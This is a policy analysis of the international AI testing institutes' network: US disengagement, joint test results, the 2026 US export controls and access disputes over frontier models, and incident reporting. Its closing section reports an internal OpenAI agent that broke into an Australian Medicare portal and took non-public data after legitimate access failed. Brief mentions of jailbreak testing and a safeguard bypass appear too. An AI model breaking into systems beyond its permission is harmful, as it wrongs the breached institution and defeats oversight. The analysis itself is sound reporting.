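Sudden events can have the same effect. Mattes gives the example of Germany, where Olaf Scholz's coalition at first made few changes to foreign policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the same coalition agreed to supply weapons to Ukraine and promised to spend much more on defence, though it was slow to carry this out.

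Britain's AI institute received its new name and narrower remit seven months after Labour took office. The change of government may have made this easier, but Britain remained a member of the network throughout.

Other members know roughly when most elections will take place, so they can arrange meetings, renew agreements or complete joint tests beforehand. They had no such warning in September 2026, when the Trump administration cut off UK AISI's access to new American models, or in October, when it reversed the decision.

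## Staying a member while doing less: the United States and the testing network

A member disengages when it stays in a body but sends it fewer people, results, data or funds. Disengagement is harder to establish than formal withdrawal, which normally comes with a dated notice. The evidence is often just a name missing from a list of participants, and it may be missing because a government stopped its institute from taking part, because the institute is short of staff, or because the members divided the work differently.

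The United States is the most important case in the testing network. It was the network's first chair and helped run its first joint test. Eight months later, the other nine members completed a joint test without it. But the United States was still a member in July 2026, when the network finished its first guidance document, which drew heavily on an American one.

### Joint leader of the first test

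The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, before the network's first meeting. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: school maths problems, reading questions that sometimes have no answer, and questions in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the maths and reading questions were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to see what happens when several institutes run the same test.

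| Institute | Maths problems answered correctly | Reading score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The three teams' maths scores at first differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When the teams compared their code and the model's transcripts, they found that their software picked out the final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score almost matched the American one.

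The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its prompts. Its score was more than nine points higher than Britain's. The US institute also ran the fourteen-language test by itself. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which led members to suggest working with native speakers in future.

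### A smaller role in February 2025

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second joint test in Paris in February 2025, about three weeks after Trump took office. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a test in two parts.

Singapore and Japan led the part on languages. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and Singapore used them to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts tested how the models handled privacy, crime and intellectual property, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, or attempts to bypass their safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from the member institutes checked the grades. The automated grades looked similar across most languages, but the human reviewers found mistakes, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

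Britain led the cybersecurity part. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Because members had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, they could review the results faster than in the pilot.

The US institute contributed "input and analysis" to the cybersecurity part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did in each joint test. It finds no sign that the US institute ran a model this time, and rates the evidence for its role as low. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list the United States as a participant.

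The US institute may have planned a smaller role before the new administration took office. Only about twelve weeks separated the publication of the two tests, and Joe Biden was president for almost nine of them.

The administration's attitude was easier to see at the AI summit in Paris that month. It left the US institute out of the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and declined to sign the summit statement. But Britain did not sign either (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*), and it became the network's coordinator ten months later. Refusing to sign a summit statement therefore reveals little about whether a country will keep testing models with others.

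### Absent from the third test

In late May 2025 Axios reported that the administration intended to rename the US institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it much the same duties as before, including international work. On 3 June, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Lutnick complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", but also promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

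Six weeks later the network published its third joint test to accompany a members' meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, every member except the United States. The test was the network's largest so far and the first to focus on AI agents, although the second had included 40 hacking tasks for agents.

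Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud. That part covered about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 tools available to the agents, and nine languages. One agent behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most 35%. For a few combinations of model and risk, the figure reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of ordinary conversations. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and topics, but it suggests that safeguards are less effective when a model can take actions as well as answer questions.

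The third test also cast doubt on automated grading. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient for most languages. The human reviewers also noticed inconsistencies in the agents' behaviour that the models missed.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on hacking tasks and varied the settings to see which mattered. Doubling the text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into software faults in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

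| Joint test | Models | Tasks | Institutes on record as running models | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, questions in fourteen languages | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safety prompts in ten languages; hacking | Australia, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom | Input and analysis on hacking |
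| July 2025 | Unnamed, some open and some closed | Agents: leaks, fraud, hacking | Australia, European Union, France, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | None on record |

The United States still sent representatives to the network's Vancouver meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya is not on the department's list of those present, although it had written new tasks for the joint test. Attendance is therefore a poor guide to how much work a member does.

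### San Diego and the loss of "safety"

The US centre hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025. Afterwards, the UK government announced the network's new name and Britain's role as coordinator. It attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and named the United States only in the list of members.

American pressure may explain why the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, but there are other possible reasons. Britain had removed the word from its own institute's name ten months earlier, so the change suited Britain, the new coordinator, as well as the United States, the first chair. The new name also described what members had mostly been doing. All three joint tests were meant to improve testing methods, and the institutes had warned against using the second one to judge whether any model was safe to release.

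The members published the results of the San Diego discussions in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle whether a test needs a "risk model", which UK AISI defines as a theory of how the characteristic being measured could lead to real-world harm. The question matters for a network founded to work on AI safety because a benchmark score can show that a model is good at chemistry, but without a risk model it does not show whether that affects public safety.

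NIST said the consensus reflected many of the US centre's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It also said the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network, including at the AI summit in India that month.

The administration welcomed a list of good testing practices but was less willing to support a shared account of the dangers. TIME reported on 3 February 2026 that the United States had declined to endorse the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of AI risks. Both decisions came within a two-week period.

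### A dismissed director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House removed the US centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

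In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only stated use for the early access is to identify which models the framework covers, and it was unclear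 whether the US centre's evaluations would be connected to it.

The following week, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they implemented the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. Others in the administration objected that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

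The centre kept testing models internally. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if the security agencies gained more control. This matters to the network because members might exchange unpublished results. It is unclear whether the order also stopped the centre from showing assessments to other institutes in confidence.

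The centre's advice also seems to have had little influence. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, although it had apparently tested one of them days before. Neither the government nor the companies had any legal duty to listen to it.

### The first guide, July 2026

The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's account of the meeting lists the United States as a member but does not name the institutes that attended. The network completed its first best-practice guide, on automated evaluations, at the same time.

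The American contribution to the guide is easy to trace. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as building on existing guidance, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's draft on automated benchmarks. The guide takes three principles for designing a test from that document:

- **Comparability:** the results should support fair comparisons between models or over time.
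- **External validity:** the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- **Cost control:** evaluators should weigh thoroughness against the computing power and staff time that it requires.

The advice on comparability addresses the problem the three institutes had in the pilot's reading test. It separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always grade in the same way. To learn which prompt works best for a particular model, they should also keep the other settings constant. But if they want to find the most a model can do, they may need to write different prompts for different models, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability.

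The guide also tells evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The second and third joint tests had shown that this check was needed. Adan and colleagues report that in the second test, the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

In other respects the guide covers less than the earlier tests did. Members had tested agents a year earlier, but the guide leaves agents to other publications. It also leaves out studies of how a model tends to behave and "uplift" studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. It doesn't explain how to interpret results either. A government could use it to run a sound test of a model's biology knowledge and still not know whether the model would help someone make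 a weapon.

Three other institutes published shorter papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about how to set priorities with limited resources. France advised starting with light tests to see whether anything is worth examining in more depth. UK AISI lists no such paper from the United States, but the US centre had already supplied the document that the main guide drew on most.

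### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned as director later that month after about three months in the job, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The administration gave no reason. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversaw the centre, took charge temporarily. That July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security weaknesses across the government. It named the Commerce Department among its participants, but not the centre.

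In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Its name then changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The official description of its work barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still calls it industry's main contact for testing and research, as NIST did in June 2025, but with "SI" replacing "AI".

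Control of the centre was changing more than the way it was described. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, so the White House was gaining influence over it well before the June order.

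Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), notes that the centre still had no permanent director. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

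It could certainly use the money, though published figures for its budget differ:

| Source | US centre's funding | Comparison with Britain's institute |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million a year | About one-eighth of the British budget |
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million in 2026 | Britain has almost six times as much |

The higher figure includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million, so the two sources differ mainly in whether they count the loan. The British institute also had more than three times as many staff.

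In late June a House committee considered a bill that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million. Extra money would help with the staff shortage, but the centre would still need permission to publish its assessments. A legal mandate might protect it better against sudden policy changes.

The Associated Press report's statement that the centre "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST has since published the centre's practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. It is also inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies, a subject missing from the network's guide. The administration has therefore restricted what the centre can publish about particular models but still allows it to publish general methods. Because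 the network now works mainly on methods, the US centre can still contribute to its guides.

### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost writes that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments". Rost's paper rates six AI governance arrangements, including the British institute, on qualities such as legitimacy and resilience. Its only source for the American withdrawal is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, about the renaming of the British institute.

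In the published record, the United States helped lead the first joint test, had a small part in the second and does not appear in the third. The network's published accounts of its work include no announcement of a US withdrawal. The founding mission statement only raised the possibility of joint exercises, so it did not commit any member to joint testing.

A small role doesn't prove disengagement either. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the three tests, but Canada translated prompts, checked grades and analysed results in the second and third. They caution that reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, and that published documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role. The evidence of disengagement is stronger for the United States because its role changed so much. Its institute ran all three benchmarks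 in the pilot but was missing from the list of participants eight months later, when every other member was on it.

Later events are harder to judge. Adan and colleagues included every joint test that the network had published by October 2026, and the most recent was from July 2025. The United States did not take part in that test, and it has had no later published test to join or refuse. The evidence therefore does not show that it has given up joint testing for good.

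### Did the narrower agenda save the network?

On a favourable reading of what happened after San Diego, members kept the United States in the network and continued their technical cooperation by concentrating on methods that an administration hostile to talk of "safety" could accept. On an unfavourable reading, they kept the United States as a member in name but gave up the network's purpose. Each reading is partly right, and the four senses of survival help show where.

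Membership remained intact, but it is not clear that the narrower agenda was the reason. The United States did not leave the network when it withdrew from other international bodies in January 2026, but the review behind those withdrawals may never have covered the network. No published account shows that the United States threatened to leave, or that the other members changed the agenda to keep it in.

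US participation offers more support for the favourable view. After missing the third joint test, the United States hosted the next meeting and supplied the main source for the first guide. It was more active in work on general methods than in testing agents for fraud or hacking. This fits the idea that the narrower agenda made cooperation easier for Washington, but NIST was already writing guidance for American evaluators and may have found it convenient to promote the same practices abroad.

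The network published three joint tests in eight months, then none in the fifteen months to October 2026. During those fifteen months it produced a list of agreed practices, a guide and several shorter papers instead. The American absence does not explain the gap, because the other nine members had just completed the largest test without the United States, and the number of institutes on record as running models had risen from three to six. More likely, the members moved their effort into guidance, since Britain had said that as coordinator it would spend 2026 turning the San Diego discussions into more detailed documents. They may also have run tests that they did not publish.

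The unfavourable view has a stronger case on the network's purpose. The founders' aims included common testing practices and shared ways to interpret tests. The guide clearly serves the first aim but leaves out the second, along with most of the tests that bear directly on misuse.

The lack of new joint tests also affects the founders' aim of helping countries in all regions take part. Kenya, the only African member, checked answers in Kiswahili in the second test and wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself, and the leading institutes still controlled the grading. But the joint tests had given Kenya a growing say in what the network measured, and a guide based mainly on an American document is a weaker substitute for those tests.

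The charge that the members abandoned their purpose still goes too far, because they needed common methods first. They could not have compared warnings about dangerous models while their scores for school maths differed by six points. But the favourable view also has a weakness, since an agreed agenda could not protect the American centre from its own government. Within a year of San Diego, the centre had lost two directors and its freedom to publish assessments, and none of the reported reasons concerned the network.

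The members plan to write more guides, particularly on agents. The US centre could contribute from its own research on methods, but there is no record of it taking part in the network's only published joint test of agents.

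## What a network loses when its largest member steps back

In July 2025, nine of the testing network's ten members completed its largest joint test without the United States, so they could evidently manage without American testers. But most of the leading models come from American companies, and the US government can stop those companies from sharing them abroad.

A pivotal member is one whose contribution the others cannot replace quickly. Kenya, for instance, checked the Kiswahili answers in the second joint test. If it had dropped out, the others might have struggled to find new reviewers, but they could have carried on in the other nine languages. A common dependency, by contrast, is one input or permission that several members rely on at once, so adding members does not remove the risk. If a government refuses permission to test a new model, every institute that needs the permission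 has to stop.

### What the United States supplies

American contributions differ greatly in how hard they would be to replace. The times given here are rough estimates.

Money would be the easiest loss to replace. The United States designated far less at the network's launch than Britain added to its own institute's funding in October 2026, so another donor could cover a missing American grant within one budget year if it chose to.

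Other institutes could also take over most routine testing almost immediately, since UK AISI is much larger than the US centre. Specialists are harder to replace. Transformer reports that the US centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Rebuilding a lost team's work could take a year, because UK AISI needed five months to build just one simulated company network.

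The network's first guide drew mainly on an American draft, which is public, so members can keep using it. Other members could probably write the next drafts within a year. Canada, France and Singapore have already published papers on testing, and AISI released parts of its research software in June 2026. If Washington lost interest in standards, competing ones might be the greater risk. In July a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the UN's telecommunications agency is also working on benchmarks.

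Classified knowledge of threats would take longer to replace. Testers need it to judge which of a model's abilities would help an attacker, and the US centre has unusual opportunities to use it. Under agreements it signed in May 2026, companies may give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Britain has a partial substitute, because its institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and in 2025 recruited its interim director from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Members without large intelligence services would need years to build similar knowledge, or have to rely on what an ally chose to tell them.

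The imbalance in computing power is greater still. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Britain has a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, and the European Commission wants to build "gigafactories" for AI, but critics say Europe is still years behind, according to Japan Today. The gap matters less for testing than for training, because an institute can usually test a model on the developer's own machines. It would matter much more if other members wanted a leading model under their own control.

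No other member can replace the United States' legal authority over the companies. The closest alternative is the European Union's AI Office, which has powers under published law to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American arrangement of June 2026, which gives the US government a first look at models above a classified threshold. But a European demand would not cancel an American order to withhold a model. Until another country has leading developers of its own, the other institutes can test the best closed models only as long as Washington does not forbid it.

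### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two institutes test the same model. The first has a 0.6 chance of passing its results to the network, and the second has a 0.8 chance. The network learns the results if either institute passes them on. Now suppose that both institutes also need permission from the same government, which grants it half the time.

| Institutes | No permission needed | Permission granted half the time |
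|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92 | 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 |
| Second only | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Both, plus a third with a chance of 0.8 | 1 − (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.98 | 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 |

In general, if *g* is the chance of permission and each *p* is an institute's chance of passing on its results once it has permission:

*P = g × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…]*

The part in square brackets can never exceed 1, so *P* can never exceed *g*. If the chance of permission is 0.5, even a hundred institutes could not give the network a better than even chance. Adding a third institute raises *P* only from 0.46 to 0.49. Raising the chance of permission to 0.6 would do more, because *P* would then be 0.55 with the original two institutes.

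The calculation assumes that, once permission is settled, one institute's failure does not change the other's chance of failing. That would not hold if both used the same faulty software, lacked the same kind of expert or came under the same diplomatic pressure. In the extreme case, the second institute succeeds whenever the first does, so the first adds nothing and the 0.92 falls to 0.80. The figure could also be higher than 0.92 if one institute works harder when it sees that the other has dropped out.

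A shared permission is easy to overlook in past records. In the example, the first institute passes on 30% of its results overall and the second 40%. From those figures alone, someone who assumed the institutes were independent would put the chance that at least one passes on a result at 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. The true figure is 0.46, because the two tend to fail on the same occasions.

The example leaves out timing. It assigns a result the same value whether it arrives before a model's release or a month after, although the later result is much less useful as a warning.

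### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. Mythos is especially good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Three days later, according to RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees.

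Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply with the US order, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched the models off for nearly everyone.

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos but strengthened the safeguards anyway, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos*. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos did not return to Australia at the same time, as Information Age's headline indicates.

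America's allies had little influence while the controls were in force. Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries.

The public record does not show whether the institutes kept access while the controls were in force. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). She also said that the models were now unavailable worldwide, and did not say that the institute still had them. The order as worded made no exception for allied governments' testers. However, Outlook Business reported that some early users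 could still access Mythos, and that it was unclear how Anthropic chose them.

UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 by late July. AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* identifies the model as Mythos 5. The institute had therefore either kept its access or regained it within four weeks.

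Even less is known about the other institutes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to use Mythos but learned after the order that it would not get access. But ENISA does not represent the EU in the testing network, so this does not show what happened to the AI Office. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the country would secure access if the US imposed further restrictions. The digital development ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that most users did not need the most advanced models and that Singapore would work with several providers.

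That advice suits a bank or a hospital, but it would not help a testing institute much, since it most needs to examine the newest models. Several American providers also share this dependency. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, reportedly at the US government's request.

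The controls did less damage to testing than to ordinary use, because the British tests had already taken place. The minister told the Lords that the government, together with the National Cyber Security Centre, had used them to advise companies and regulators. But an institute that lost access in June could not repeat its tests to check whether Anthropic's strengthened safeguards worked. An order issued before the first round of tests would have done far more damage.

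### The "trusted partners" idea

The G7 summit in Évian, France, opened on 15 June, three days after the order. Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give non-American partners access to advanced American models. According to Japan Today, the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Diplomatic sources told The National that the talks on sharing models were "delicate and evolving".

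French President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist", although he welcomed the recognition that advanced models could be dangerous (Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). He also said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing.

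The scheme would have helped the testing network only indirectly. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments assessing a model, for independent evaluators testing its safety, and for defenders using it to find flaws in their own systems. The G7 discussion was mainly about access for defenders. A trusted partner might receive a model only after its release, with its safeguards in place, whereas an institute needs it earlier and sometimes with the safeguards removed.

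A version that included testing could still have been valuable. In the worked example, making permission more likely helped more than adding an institute, and a standing promise of access would make permission more likely for every institute it covered. But the United States would presumably decide who counted as trusted, and could change its mind. Four of the network's members (Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are also outside the G7, although Kenya and South Korea attended the summit as guests.

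Macron expected progress within weeks, but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. On 2 July, just after the controls ended, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and was judging partners more by how they could help the United States win the AI race than by shared values.

### Testing by agreement with the companies

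UK AISI gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies, without going through the US centre. If those agreements are reliable, the network's remaining members can still learn about American models after American testers leave.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none that the US centre did. By this measure, the British institute was the more useful tester of American models, and the network would have lost little if the US centre had stopped work.

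The comparison may be unfair to the American centre, which could no longer publish its assessments and may have found weaknesses it could not disclose. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so some American work may have reached Britain without becoming public. Still, the system cards show that a company can work closely with a foreign institute while its own government's testers have a less visible role.

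They do not show what happens when that government objects. In September 2026 it did.

| Models | Date in 2026 | UK AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Fable 5 | June | Tested both |
| GPT-5.6 | June | Credited with findings in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Tested |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none, after a White House request |
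| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Tests under way by 12 October |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to test before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this restriction but had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

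Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

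That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested, or US authorities had already finished reviewing Astra. The request was for the Americans to go first, and it did not rule out British tests later. But if the American review lasts until a model's release date, the delay prevents British testing before release, just as a ban would.

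How much access UK AISI lost is uncertain. The companies did not confirm that they had withheld the September models (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives talked (NDTV Profit).

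### Could the direct route survive sustained opposition?

If the United States steps back, the remaining members probably can't test the most advanced American models that companies keep on their own servers. In June the US government used a legal order, but in September a request seems to have been enough, at least for Anthropic. Mint reports that the company appeared to be complying.

Companies have strong reasons to comply, because the US government is a large customer and can punish them in other ways. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. Harris and Cho explain that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. A company may fight that hard to protect its own business, but it has much less to gain from suing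 over a foreign institute's right to test its models. RUSI adds that without a common standard for access, each company has to negotiate with the government alone.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects the restrictions to grow because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

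Events so far only partly support him. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the administration dropped its September request within about three weeks of the first reports. Companies benefit when skilled outsiders find weaknesses before criminals do, and so does a government worried about attacks on American systems. This may explain why access was restored both times. But a few weeks can be the only time available to test a model before release. UK AISI had already missed that chance with Mythos 5.1 when its access was restored in October.

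If Washington closed the route for good, the other members could still test models that anyone can download, as they did in the first two joint tests. Nobody can withdraw a copy that an institute already has. RUSI reports that some downloadable models are approaching the leading systems on cybersecurity benchmarks, although for now closed models remain the most capable at exploiting software flaws. The network could therefore still study many of the same dangers, but often some months after the American companies and their government first saw them.

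## How an incident report reaches another government

When an institute can't test a model before release, as UK AISI couldn't with Mythos 5.1, it relies more on incident reports. The company first has to notice an incident and decide that it is serious enough to report. It may then tell its own government, which may warn others, or tell the affected country directly. Either way, an official in the receiving government has to read the report and pass it to someone who can act.

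In the best-documented case so far, a company used the direct route, and its warning took almost three months to arrive.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

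The harm was small. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal holds aggregated figures on healthcare use and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about how long OpenAI took to tell his government.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
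|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
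| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

*OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports the September meeting and dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Some reports give 18 June for the breach. Time zones probably explain both differences.

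OpenAI learned of the breach after 54 days and took another 29 days to tell Australia. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later admitted that the company should have been much faster.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public sends tips about weaknesses in the agency's systems. In the email, OpenAI did explain that its model had run instructions on the server and read internal files, and it offered a briefing. But staff checked that inbox once a day, and about 36 hours passed before they saw the message. They then spent several days confirming the flaw before the news moved up through the government.

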